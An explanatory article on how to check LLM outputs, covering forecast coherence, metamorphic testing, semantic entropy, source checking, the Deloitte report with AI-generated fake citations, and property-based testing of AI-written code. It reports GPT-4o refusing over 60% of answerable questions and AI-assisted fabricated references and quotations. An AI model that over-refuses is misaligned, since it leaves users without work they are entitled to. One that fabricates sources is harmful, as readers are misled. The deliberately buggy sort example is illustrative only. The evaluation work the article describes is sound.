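The researchers also tested forecasts by two language models of the time, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The probabilities a model gives to an event and its opposite should add up to one, and its forecasts of the men's 100 metres world record should never get slower in later years. GPT-4 strongly violated the first rule on 10.9% of question pairs and rules like the second on 16% of questions. It failed 58.8% of the time on Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite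 question and answer both together, its failures on opposites fell to 2.9%, but it did no better on paraphrased questions or Bayes' rule.

In the legal tests, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects and to versions of them with better or worse criminal records. For 78 suspects (5%), it refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Lawyers might disagree about whether these people should have had bail, but hardly anyone would defend both decisions. The other legal model predicted human rights violations. Its predictions were stable when the researchers paraphrased a random fact in a case, but half of its "no violation" predictions flipped when they paraphrased the fact it weighted most heavily.

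### Turning a contradiction into a bet

Counting violations treats a slight mismatch between forecasts like a large one. Betting can be used to measure the size of the mismatch. Suppose a model forecasts a central bank's decision in June. It gives a probability of 0.6 that the bank will cut interest rates, 0.3 that the bank will cut them and unemployment will rise, and 0.2 that the bank will cut them and unemployment will not rise. The last two probabilities should add up to 0.6 because they cover every way the bank could cut rates, but they add up to 0.5.

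Suppose the model had to buy and sell contracts that pay £1 if an event happens, each priced in pounds at the model's probability for that event. A trader could sell the model a contract on A for £0.60 and buy the other two from it for £0.30 and £0.20, which would leave her with £0.10.

| What happens | She pays on A | She receives on "A and B" | She receives on "A and not B" | Her profit, with the £0.10 |
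|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | £1 | £1 | nothing | £0.10 |
| A and not B | £1 | nothing | £1 | £0.10 |
| Not A | nothing | nothing | nothing | £0.10 |

A set of bets that makes money whatever happens is a *Dutch book*. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that nobody can make a Dutch book against a finite set of forecasts exactly when the forecasts are coherent, meaning that some probability distribution fits all of them. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence as the largest guaranteed profit per pound staked. Here the trader staked £1 on each of three contracts for a guaranteed profit of £0.10, so the measure is 0.1 divided by 3, or about 0.033. The smallest repair is the same size. Lowering the forecast for A by 0.033 and raising the other two by the same amount makes them coherent, and any other repair would move at least one forecast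 by at least that much.

The repaired forecasts are slightly more accurate whatever happens. Forecasters often measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between each probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In each of the three cases in the table, the repair lowers the three forecasts' average score by about 0.001. Coherent forecasts can still be inaccurate. Forecasts of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would pass the test even if the bank had already ruled out a cut. In Andrews and Sarkar's example, a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is coherent.

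### How far consistency tracks accuracy

Coherence could still be a useful sign of accuracy if forecasters who contradict themselves also tend to be wrong. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested this with ten logical relations and questions whose outcomes were already known. The questions came from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold and from news articles. The forecasters were models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, given various instructions. The paper also measured inconsistency by a trader's guaranteed profit, but it assumed a market in which prices move as she trades, so its figures aren't comparable with the 0.1 above.

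The table gives correlations across forecasters between inconsistency and the Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

| Measure | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) should equal P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) and P(not A) should add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) should fit P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
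| All ten relations combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| For comparison: errors on MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional probability check tracked accuracy closely, while others were useless or misleading on one set of questions. The last row matters because a better model is likely to be both more consistent and more accurate. By this measure, the ten checks together predicted forecasting accuracy only slightly better than a general exam did. Another statistical measure of inconsistency did better, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. Forecasters that did worse than answering 50% every time were excluded because including them would have made the relationship look stronger.

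Making a forecaster more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built one that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted the answers to fit together better. It became more consistent on the relations used for the adjustment, but not reliably on the others, and it didn't reliably become more accurate. The small guaranteed gain in the central bank example helps explain why. The researchers also point out that a forecaster can pass three of the ten checks by answering 50% to every question. A model trained or selected on a few known relations may have learned only to satisfy those relations.

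Improving a model's accuracy to make it more consistent may work better than improving its consistency to make it more accurate. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the outcomes of real forecasts in 2025, and its violations on this benchmark fell even though they had not trained it to be consistent. Newer evidence suggests that reconciling forecasts can also help if it draws on more than the numbers. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a system that examined the reasoning behind conflicting forecasts before revising them, and reports significant gains in both consistency and accuracy.

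### How recent models do

Recent models seem to handle the easiest checks well. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested whether the probabilities models gave to an event's possible outcomes were consistent with simple logical relations, such as two outcomes excluding each other. Most models did extremely well.

Models are still often incoherent on harder checks. Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models a share's returns over the previous 60 days and asked 14 related questions about the next day's return, each in a separate session. One model gave a probability of 0.40 that the return would fall in one range, 0.38 that it would fall in the next range up, and 0.82 that it would fall in either, although the first two add up to 0.78. The average profit that someone could guarantee by betting against a model's answers ran from 0.2% of the stake for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August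 2025, to 19.9% for Mistral Small 3.2. Making the Mistral model's 14 answers coherent would therefore have meant changing at least one of them by about 20 percentage points on average.

The more coherent models were generally also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, while their incoherence differed by a factor of nearly 100. A model can therefore become much more consistent with little change in accuracy. Adding a news headline about the company to the prompt made the forecasts less coherent, and irrelevant details could increase incoherence tenfold. A user who tests a model with questions that lack such additions may find fewer contradictions than the model would produce in ordinary use.

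How someone obtains a probability can matter as much as which model they ask. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked Qwen3.8-27B for the probability of a statement and of its negation. On average, the sum differed from 1 by 0.12 when the model wrote out its probabilities, and by 0.29 when the researchers read them from the weights the model gave to possible first words of its answer.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested seven models on a relation that requires more reasoning. Suppose a newspaper reports that a factory will close. Based on the newspaper's record, a model estimates a 70% chance that the newspaper is a careful source. In separate sessions, the model gives the report a 90% chance of being true if the newspaper is careful and 50% if it is careless. These answers imply that the report is true with a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 78%. If the model answers 60% when asked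 directly whether the report is true, it has contradicted itself.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points between the direct answer and the implied one. Claude Haiku 5.5 did worst, with a gap equivalent to about nine points for probabilities near 50%. All seven models had small gaps when the task was a straightforward calculation. The largest gaps came from claims that combined several linked facts and described the evidence only in words.

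Potash also found that contradiction was linked to error within each model, which is what someone checking a single answer needs. He measured both in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where the gap between 78% and 60% is about 0.86. When the gap was above 0.5, the direct answer was on average between 2.2 and 4.8 times as far from the truth as when the gap was 0.1 or less. Part of this is automatic, as he points out, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The answers that passed were still off by the equivalent of roughly 5 to 10 percentage points near 50%. The study is also small and has one author, and GPT-6.1 Sol had only two gaps above 0.5.

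Which answer to keep after a contradiction depended on the model. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the implied answer was closer to the truth in 64% of the cases with large gaps. For Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer was more accurate on average.

### Changing the input on purpose

These checks are examples of *metamorphic testing*, which three computer scientists proposed in 1998 for programs that lack an oracle. A *metamorphic relation* is the rule that links a change in the input to the outputs. Zheng and colleagues divide the work into four steps. The tester chooses an original input, alters it according to the relation, runs the system on both versions and checks whether the outputs satisfy the relation.

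*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) gives an example with GPT-4o. The original input stated that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and asked which geological features glaciers form. The model had to answer from that information alone or write "unknown". It wrote "unknown", which was right, because the text doesn't mention anything that glaciers form. The testers then added spaces to the input, which shouldn't change the answer, and the model answered "cirque". A program could detect the fault by comparing the two answers, without knowing which was correct.

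Someone has to write a relation only once, and a program can then apply it to any number of inputs. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) presents this as the main attraction, because people can't label millions of test cases by hand. The largest study of the method on LLMs, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), searched 1,024 papers and catalogued 191 relations for 24 language tasks. Most require the output to stay the same, for example when someone paraphrases the input or swaps two letters. Others require a particular change. If a model describes Charles I as the father of Charles II, swapping the names should turn "father" into "son".

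The researchers implemented 36 relations and applied them to three models on four tasks: answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and naming how two people or things are related. They ran about 561,000 test groups, each containing an original input and one or more altered versions. The models broke the relation in 18% of groups on average, but the rate for individual relations ranged from zero to 80%. The study appeared in November 2025 but tested versions of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 from 2023 and 2024, so the 18% is not an estimate for current models.

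Because the tasks came with correct answers, Cho and colleagues could also compare the test results with the truth. In about 53% of groups, the original answer was right and the group passed. In 27%, the original answer was wrong but the group still passed. The other groups failed, 11% with a right original answer and 10% with a wrong one. (The total is 101% because of rounding.) Groups with a right original answer therefore passed about 83% of the time (*t*), and groups with a wrong one about 73% (*f*), so a pass raises the probability that the original answer is correct from about 63% to 66%.

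Even that small gain comes largely from combining results from easy and hard tasks. On questions about a passage, 76% of the original answers were right, the same share as among those that passed. On each of the other tasks, the share was higher among answers that passed by only about one percentage point or less. A failure was equally uninformative about the original answer, because the fault was often in the altered version, as it was with the cirque. These figures are averages over single relations, and some answers that the researchers counted as wrong were probably acceptable. Still, they suggest that metamorphic tests of this sort are much more useful for finding faults in a system than for deciding whether to trust one of its answers.

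Terragni recommends that developers write five to ten relations for their own system, run them whenever the model or the instructions change, and watch whether the failure rate rises. Someone checking a single answer would do better to ask about different facts that bear on it, as Potash did, because a model that has misunderstood a passage will probably misunderstand a paraphrase in the same way. Separate questions about the source's reliability and about what follows from it are more likely to reveal a mistake.

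### Where false alarms come from

The researchers inspected a sample of the violations by hand (the paper gives its size as 937 in one place and 967 in another) and judged about 62% to be real faults and the rest false alarms. The proportion of false alarms ranged from zero to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

The most common cause was an alteration that changed the input too much or too little. One relation introduces a misspelling, which should not affect the answer, but it turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile. Answering that question differently is hardly an error. Replacing a word with a synonym can cause a subtler problem. Changing "great" to "superb" in a film review leaves it positive, but a model that rates reviews on a numerical scale may be right to give the altered version a higher score.

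In other cases the comparison of outputs went wrong. A small language model scored how similar two answers were in meaning, and the program treated scores above 0.8 as a match. The program often failed to match "unknown" with other ways of saying the same thing, which accounted for 31% of the false alarms on questions about a passage. Some questions also have several right answers. "Son" and "successor" both describe Charles II's relation to Charles I, so a model that gives one and then the other hasn't contradicted itself.

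Repeating the test doesn't reliably remove false alarms. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failed groups nine more times. Among the groups they had inspected, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms failed all ten runs. False alarms caused by a bad alteration were the most persistent, because the model received the same faulty input every time. A tester can avoid many false alarms by choosing alterations that a program can make exactly and outputs that come from a short list. For example, when the models had to choose between entailment, contradiction and neutral, comparing the outputs caused no false alarms.

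### Asking the same question ten times

A user can also look for contradictions by asking the same question several times, because an LLM's answer may vary from run to run. If the model is guessing, its answers are likely to disagree. Comparing their wording would be misleading, because "1932" and "It opened in 1932" are the same answer.

*Semantic entropy* measures disagreement in meaning. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues proposed it in 2023, and Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues explored it further in *Nature* in 2024. The user samples several answers and puts two in the same group if each entails the other. In the simplest version, the share of answers in each group then goes into the formula for entropy:

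**H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ**

Here *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, and the sum runs over all the groups. Suppose someone asks ten times when a bridge opened. Seven answers give 1932, two give 1934 and one gives 1936. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The entropy would be zero if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 nats if each had a different one.

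A failure condition might be an entropy above 0.5, in which case the user abstains. Setting that threshold well requires past answers already known to be right or wrong. The grouping can also cause false rejections. "It opened in March 1932" entails "It opened in 1932", but the reverse isn't true, so a strict comparison would put them in different groups and count agreement as disagreement.

Potash's results show that repeating a question reveals some inconsistencies but not others. He asked some of his questions in three wordings. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap between direct and implied answers, but GLM's gap mostly varied around zero across wordings, so averaging several answers would reduce it. Much of Gemini's gap remained in all three.

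### Errors that never vary

Now suppose the bridge opened in 1936 and all ten answers give 1932. The entropy is zero, the lowest possible value, but every answer is false. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a *self-consistent error* in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning. They tested models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, all of which are now old.

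Methods of detecting errors were scored by the chance that they would rate a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so a coin toss would score 0.5. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. It was often worse than a coin toss on the self-consistent errors because they varied even less than some right answers did.

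The scores are low partly because the researchers had selected errors on which the samples agreed. It is more worrying that, on a set of science questions, larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more, while making far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample. Errors that repeated sampling can't detect therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors. It is uncertain whether this is still true of the models people use in late 2026, since the largest that Tan and colleagues tested had 72 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

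Asking the model directly whether its answer was true also worked less well on self-consistent errors, and so did using a *probe*, a small program that the researchers trained to recognise errors from a model's internal activity. Adding a second probe, which read a different model's activity as it processed the same answer, improved the detection of self-consistent errors. Scores for these errors rose from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. Probes require access to a model's internal activity, which companies that offer their models only as an online service generally don't provide.

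The second model helped because it often didn't share the mistake. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. This figure isn't directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60% for shared wrong answers, which covers only questions that both models got wrong. Here, Llama could avoid sharing an error by answering correctly, by making a different mistake or by varying its answers. A user who compares the two models would therefore see many of Qwen's self-consistent errors as disagreements, though the disagreement alone would not show which model was right.

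## How is an output checked against its sources?

A reviewer checks an output against its sources by splitting the output into single claims, finding the passage that should support each one, and labeling each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed. These labels correspond to entailment, contradiction and neutrality between two sentences, where the source passage takes the place of the first sentence and the claim is the second.

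Suppose an AI-written market report says "Sales fell 12% in 2025 because of tariffs" and cites the company's annual report. The annual report gives sales of £50 million for 2024 and £44 million for 2025, but no reason for the fall. It therefore supports the claim that sales fell 12% but doesn't address the claim that tariffs were the cause. A checker who had to give the whole sentence one label would either accept the unsupported cause or reject the correct figure. Splitting the sentence into separate claims avoids this, and also allows a system to drop the claims with the lowest confidence and keep the rest.

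Carelessly splitting an output into separate claims can lose one of them. If the checker splits a causal claim into "sales fell 12%" and "there were tariffs in 2025", good sources may support both, but nobody will check whether the tariffs caused the fall. A careless split can also drop qualifiers. A source could support one of "sales in Germany fell 12%" and "sales fell 12%" and contradict the other.

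The labels also take different amounts of work. One passage can be enough to support or contradict a claim, but a checker has to read the whole source before saying that it doesn't address the claim.

### Why silence and contradiction need different responses

A claim that the source doesn't address may well be true. Tariffs may have caused the fall in sales even if the annual report doesn't mention them. The user can look for a better source, cut the claim about tariffs, or present it as the writer's own guess.

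Suppose the annual report blames a factory closure and states that no tariffs applied to the company's products. The source then contradicts the claim. Even if a newspaper article blames tariffs, the user would still need to find out which source is right before using the sentence. She would also have reason to check the rest of the output more closely, because the AI system seems to have ignored or misread a source it cited.

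A checker shouldn't stop at the first passage that supports a claim, because another source, or a later page of the same one, may contradict it.

### How well models find contradictions

Many AI systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches documents and an LLM then answers from them. Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025), in *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems*, tested whether LLMs could find contradictions in the fetched documents. Some contradictions were within a single document, some were between two documents, and some, called "conditional" contradictions, involved three. For example, one document might state that a family always spends its winter holidays in the tropics, and another that it goes skiing every winter. Both could be true unless a third document adds that the family takes only one holiday a year.

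Researchers had Claude 3 Sonnet write contradictions, which they put into sets of ordinary documents. They then asked four models whether each of 1,867 sets contained a contradiction, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. Claude 3 Sonnet did best when given that instruction. It found 56.6% of the contradictory sets, and 95.1% of the sets it flagged were contradictory. The same instruction cut the share that Llama 3.3 70B found from 53.5% to 19.8%.

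Gokul and colleagues conclude that models are very reliable when they flag a contradiction. But 62.5% of their sets contained one, far more than most users would expect to encounter. The published figures imply that Claude wrongly flagged about 34 of the 700 sets without a contradiction, or 4.9%. If only one set in ten contained a contradiction, just 56% of Claude's flags would be correct at the same error rates.

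Contradictions between two documents were the easiest to find. Claude found 83% of them, but only about 45% of the documents that contradicted themselves. The 83% figure is encouraging because checking an output against a source also means comparing two texts. However, many of the contradictions between documents were blunt. For example, one document described a program as an Apple application for the Macintosh, and another stated that it was not.

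Two human annotators noticed only 17 of 40 conditional contradictions. The researchers attribute this to how subtle the contradictions were, but in their printed example, the first two documents are identical, so no third document could make them incompatible. That may be a printing mistake, but if it isn't, some of the contradictions counted as missed by people and models did not exist.

A newer model detected a smaller share of contradictions, though it was tested on far fewer cases. *Supplementary Material S5*, from a preprint on checking medical answers, covers 23 answers that the study's reference labels mark as contradicted by the evidence. GPT-5.5 labelled four of them contradicted, 14 insufficiently supported and five supported. *Additional file 1*, from the same study, gives a confidence interval of 7% to 37% for the model's detection rate.

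Some of these misses were due to problems with the test cases. In nine cases the researchers had cut the evidence short, so some or all of the contradicting text was missing. A second reviewer agreed that the evidence contradicted the answer in only 13 of the 23 cases. That leaves nine cases with complete evidence and an agreed label, and GPT-5.5 found the contradiction in three of them. On an earlier first pass through a smaller sample, without seeing the reference labels, the same reviewer had also missed all seven contradictions.

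In one of the nine, the answer was yes and the evidence was a statistically non-significant result. Whether such a result contradicts a claim can depend on how the claim is worded. It contradicts "the trial showed that the drug works" but not "the drug works", because the trial may have been too small to detect the effect.

GPT-5.5 mostly mistook contradiction for insufficient evidence. *Supplementary Material S5* describes this as arguably more dangerous than calling the claim supported, because users may read "insufficient" as neutral. Whether it is more dangerous depends on the failure condition. If a user rejects only claims labelled contradicted, 19 of the 23 wrong answers would get through. If she withholds every claim not labelled supported, five would. The stricter rule also withholds true claims that the source doesn't cover, but it seems much better for important decisions.

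### Whether models decline when the sources fall short

A model can do part of this check itself by declining to answer when its documents don't justify an answer. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, started with questions that leading models could answer correctly from the documents provided. They then had LLMs spoil the question or the documents in one of six ways:

- removing a necessary fact
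- adding a fact that contradicts another
- making the wording ambiguous
- asking about something that the documents show doesn't exist
- asking for detail that the documents don't go into
- asking for an opinion that facts can't settle

Each change came in three strengths. The mildest left the question answerable, while the other two should have led the model to decline and give the right reason. Claude 4 Sonnet, the best of more than 30 models on questions with a single document, did so 73.0% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 was the best on questions with several documents, at 47.4%, compared with 36.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Larger models did no better, nor did models that reasoned longer.

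These scores understate how often models declined, because a model that declined for the wrong reason got no credit. Some questions were also faulty; a human expert rejected about 12% of a sample of the multi-document ones. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

GPT-4o was too cautious on single-document questions. It answered only 4.3% of those it should have declined, but it also refused more than 60% of those it could have answered. Because it answered answerable questions up to nine times as often as unanswerable ones, an answer was fairly good evidence that the document justified one. A refusal was much weaker evidence that the document did not, and when GPT-4o did recognise a problem, it often named the wrong one.

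### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for A$440,000, to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. Deloitte delivered its 237-page final report in July 2025. The report cited nonexistent books and articles and included a made-up quotation from a judge.

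Emails that DEWR, as the department is known, later released show that an official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" three days before delivery. The list included missing page numbers and broken links in 11 footnotes. Most of the links had a stray space in the address, but three led to a "page not found" error.

Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at the University of Sydney, found up to 20 errors in a Deloitte report for the Australian government after it was published and alerted the media, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. One footnote credited his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford with a book he had never heard of, apparently outside her field.

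Deloitte first told DEWR that the errors were confined to footnotes and the reference list. In September, Deloitte wrote to the Department of Finance that its staff had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. DEWR replied that nobody had told it this, and demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. In an apology letter that October, Deloitte (2025) accepted that its staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. It has maintained throughout that the errors did not affect its findings.

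### Which check would have caught which error

| Error in the report | Failure condition that would have caught it | What would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| A book that Crawford never wrote | The publisher's catalogue has no such title | A real book that doesn't support the claim |
| A case number that belongs to an unrelated migration case | The number leads to a case with a different name | The right case, wrongly summarised |
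| An invented quotation from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order | The order doesn't contain the quoted words | A genuine quotation taken out of context |
| An article under the wrong title, possibly cited for a view it opposes | A reader can't find the claim in the article | A fair citation of an unrepresentative article |

Checking the first three conditions requires no expertise. Anyone can see that the court order has no paragraph 25. DEWR's list of references runs to footnote 141, and one person could look them all up in about 12 hours at five minutes each.

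The fourth condition requires someone to read the cited article and use judgement. Deloitte cited Terry Carney, a welfare law scholar, to support a modular design for the penalty system. A journalist objected that Carney's article argues against excessively restrictive conditions on welfare. Deloitte replied that a modular design would allow more human review of complex cases, so the conflict was "largely academic". A checker who isn't an expert should escalate a dispute like this.

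Some errors can be caught without a source, by checking the output's arithmetic. In 2026 Deloitte wrote a report for Western Australia on merging universities, which listed costs of $514 million and $145 million but gave their total as $399 million, according to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*. The correct total is $659 million. Deloitte had used AI for research, summaries and proofreading, but it isn't clear whether AI was involved in the sums.

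### Repairing a citation

Replacing a false citation with a real one doesn't establish that the new source supports the claim. Deloitte's first report cited six different passages, with page numbers, from a non-existent book attributed to Crawford. In the corrections it sent DEWR, Deloitte replaced all six citations with the same chapter by Crawford and two other authors, without page numbers. The chapter exists, so it passes the first check in the table, but the list of corrections doesn't show whether it supports six separate statements.

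Rudge noticed something similar in the revised report, where several real references had replaced a single invented one. He told reporters that the original claim therefore probably hadn't been based on any particular source, according to Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*. That's a reasonable suspicion, though a writer may know something from general reading and cite it badly. It is safer to look for evidence for and against the claim, and to delete the claim if nothing supports it.

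Checkers also make mistakes. DEWR marked each of Deloitte's references "accurate" or "review required". It passed an article by Carney that one Deloitte document placed in the *Monash University Law Review* and the other in the *UNSW Law Journal Forum*. The title and year were the same, so at least one of those citations was probably wrong. DEWR also marked interview records "accurate" with a note that they were on file and not public, which leaves it unclear whether anyone had opened them. A separate label for "could not check" would have avoided this. The spreadsheet of results has no column for whether a reference supported the sentence it was attached to. Deloitte's corrected version came out in October 2025, and a further corrected version replaced it in February 2026, according to DEWR's web page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

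### Wrong sources, unfair selections and missing facts

Even if the source supports every claim in an output, the source itself may be wrong. A second source that agrees with it adds evidence only if its authors got their information independently.

The AI system may also have chosen its sources unfairly. Suppose four analysts attribute a fall in sales to weak demand and a fifth blames tariffs. A report that cites only the fifth can mislead even if it quotes him accurately. To test for this, someone who hasn't seen the report could search for explanations of the fall. The failure condition might be that at least two equally well-informed sources give a different main cause from the one in the report.

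Omissions are harder to catch because there is no claim to label. Suppose sales had risen 40% in 2024, before the 12% fall. A market report that mentions only the fall would make a company coming down from an exceptional year look as if it were in decline. To find such omissions, the checker has to start from the source. Before reading the output, she lists the facts a reader would need, then looks for each one in the output. She can probably list them all for a two-page lease, but for a long research report she would first have to know which sources the AI system failed to find.

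## How do you find an input on which AI-written code fails?

Someone who can't tell whether a program is right by reading it can still run it on different inputs until one gives a wrong result. That input is a *counterexample* to the claim that the program works. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, write claims of this kind as a rule about every input *x*:

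**For every x, if pre(x), then P(x, f(x))**

Here *f(x)* is the program's output, *pre(x)* is the condition an input must meet, and *P* is what must then be true of the output. A counterexample is an input that meets the condition but makes *P* false.

Suppose an LLM writes a function that should split a restaurant bill as evenly as possible in whole pence, with shares that add up to the bill. It splits £10 among three people as £3.33 each, which makes £9.99, so this input shows that the function is wrong. If the function crashes when there are no diners, that is a counterexample only if the user wanted it to handle that case. Arguments about whether a failure is a fault are often about which inputs the program had to accept.

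### Three examples and a rule

Now suppose the user asks for a function that sorts a list of whole numbers, and the LLM writes this in Python:

```python
def sort_numbers(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))
```

The user tries [3, 1, 2], [5, −2, 0] and an empty list, and the function sorts all three correctly. But the function uses `set`, which discards repeated numbers, so it returns [1, 4] for [4, 1, 4].

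The user's three checks are *example-based tests*, in which a person picks each input and works out the right output. In a *property-based test*, the tester writes a general rule for the output, and code called a generator supplies the inputs. The rule may be a metamorphic relation between two outputs. Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based tests, tries 100 inputs by default.

The first rule that comes to mind is that the output must be in ascending order. The faulty function never breaks it, because [1, 4] is in order. Requiring the output to contain the same set of numbers as the input doesn't help either, because a set ignores repeats. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, gave an AI agent this very rule for sorting as an example of a valuable property. To expose the fault, the test has to count how often each number appears:

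```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_sort(xs):
    ys = sort_numbers(xs)
    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(xs)
```

When Hypothesis generates a list with a repeated value, the last line fails. It then searches for a smaller list that still fails, and here it would probably report [0, 0].

Even with a good rule, a test can only find a fault if its inputs trigger it. Suppose the code fails only when a list contains a repeated number. If the generator makes lists of ten numbers between 1 and 100, 37% of them contain a repeat, and 100 lists are almost certain to expose the fault. If the numbers go up to a million, 100 lists have less than a 0.5% chance of exposing it, so the same rule gives a test with almost no severity against this fault. In a test of the database PostgreSQL by Naziri and colleagues, an AI agent drew the values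 for sorting rows from only five numbers and a blank, so rows often tied. The test found a fault that occurs only when rows tie.

If the code passes on 100 generated inputs, you can rule out only a failure rate above about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate applies to inputs from the generator, and users may supply very different ones.

### Solving a problem and breaking a solution

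A programmer who reads the sorting function might notice `set` and immediately try a list with a repeated item. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether LLMs could find such failing inputs for harder programs. Its benchmark, REFUTE, contains 324 wrong solutions from the programming competition site Codeforces, and human experts had found a failing input for each one.

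The model received the problem, the input format and the wrong solution. It had to write a program to generate a counterexample, so it could construct inputs too large or intricate to type out. The attempt succeeded if the input obeyed the problem's rules and the wrong solution's output differed from that of a correct solution that the researchers had withheld.

| Model | Problems it could solve (estimated) | Wrong solutions broken, from the prompt alone | Broken when it could run code | Broken when it also saw a correct solution |
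|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7% | 9.3% | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 5.8% | 8.6% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 2.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 4.6% | 3.0% | 2.2% |

The gap is large for the two models that were good at solving problems, and much smaller for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The columns aren't directly comparable, because Sinha and colleagues estimated the first from the models' Codeforces ratings and selected wrong solutions subtle enough to need an expert. Still, it's surprising that seeing a correct solution made so little difference.

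DeepSeek-V3 got the highest score with a less clever method, breaking 15.1% of the wrong solutions when it had a correct solution and wrote a randomised search. Without the correct solution, most models did worse with random search, although it broke some programs that they had failed to break by other means. A user who wants an LLM to break a fast but complicated program could therefore start by getting a slow, simple version to compare it with.

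All these models are now old. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later agent that runs the program it is attacking. For example, to check whether the code mishandles a network with two separate parts, it tries a tiny one before building a large input. A counterexample counts only if the input is valid, a trusted solution handles it correctly, and the program under attack fails on it. Competitive programmers inspected 600 of the agent's counterexamples and found all of them valid. The researchers report that existing test sets rejected significantly more wrong solutions with such inputs added.

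*Spec-Driven PBT* (Shukla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on a current model. It tested two agents, both running Claude Opus 5, on a benchmark of 365 bugs that the benchmark's developers had planted in open-source Python libraries. One agent's tests exposed 321 of the bugs (88%) and the other's exposed 309 (85%). A bug counted only if a test failed on the broken code and passed on the correct code, so an agent couldn't score by writing tests that reject everything. These rates are about nine times the best prompt-only score on REFUTE, but the tasks are too different for the comparison to measure progress. The agents had documentation and could run many tests, and a planted bug may be easier to find than an error that got past a competitive programmer.

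### Bugs that developers confirmed

Researchers who plant bugs know in advance which faults a test should find. When an agent tests ordinary software, only its maintainers can say whether a failure is a fault, and two studies asked them. Both studies mostly tested established software rather than newly generated code, but the method is the same for either.

Maaz and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that reads a piece of code and its documentation, proposes properties the code should satisfy, writes and runs tests for them, and decides whether each failure is a bug. Naziri and colleagues later gave nearly the same instructions to Claude Opus 5 and tested Python libraries as well as programs that take queries, settings or code as input, such as databases and compilers.

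| | Maaz and colleagues | Naziri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Code tested | 933 modules from 100 Python packages | 742 features of ten large programs |
| Bugs reported to developers | 5 | 180 |
| Confirmed | 3 | 109 |
| Rejected or called intended | 1 | 3 |
| No verdict yet | 1 | 68 |

In the larger study, developers had confirmed 61% of the reports and rejected 2%. Of the 109 confirmed bugs, 65 were new and 44 had also been reported by other people. Those 44 still count as discoveries because the other people's reports appeared after the model's training data ended.

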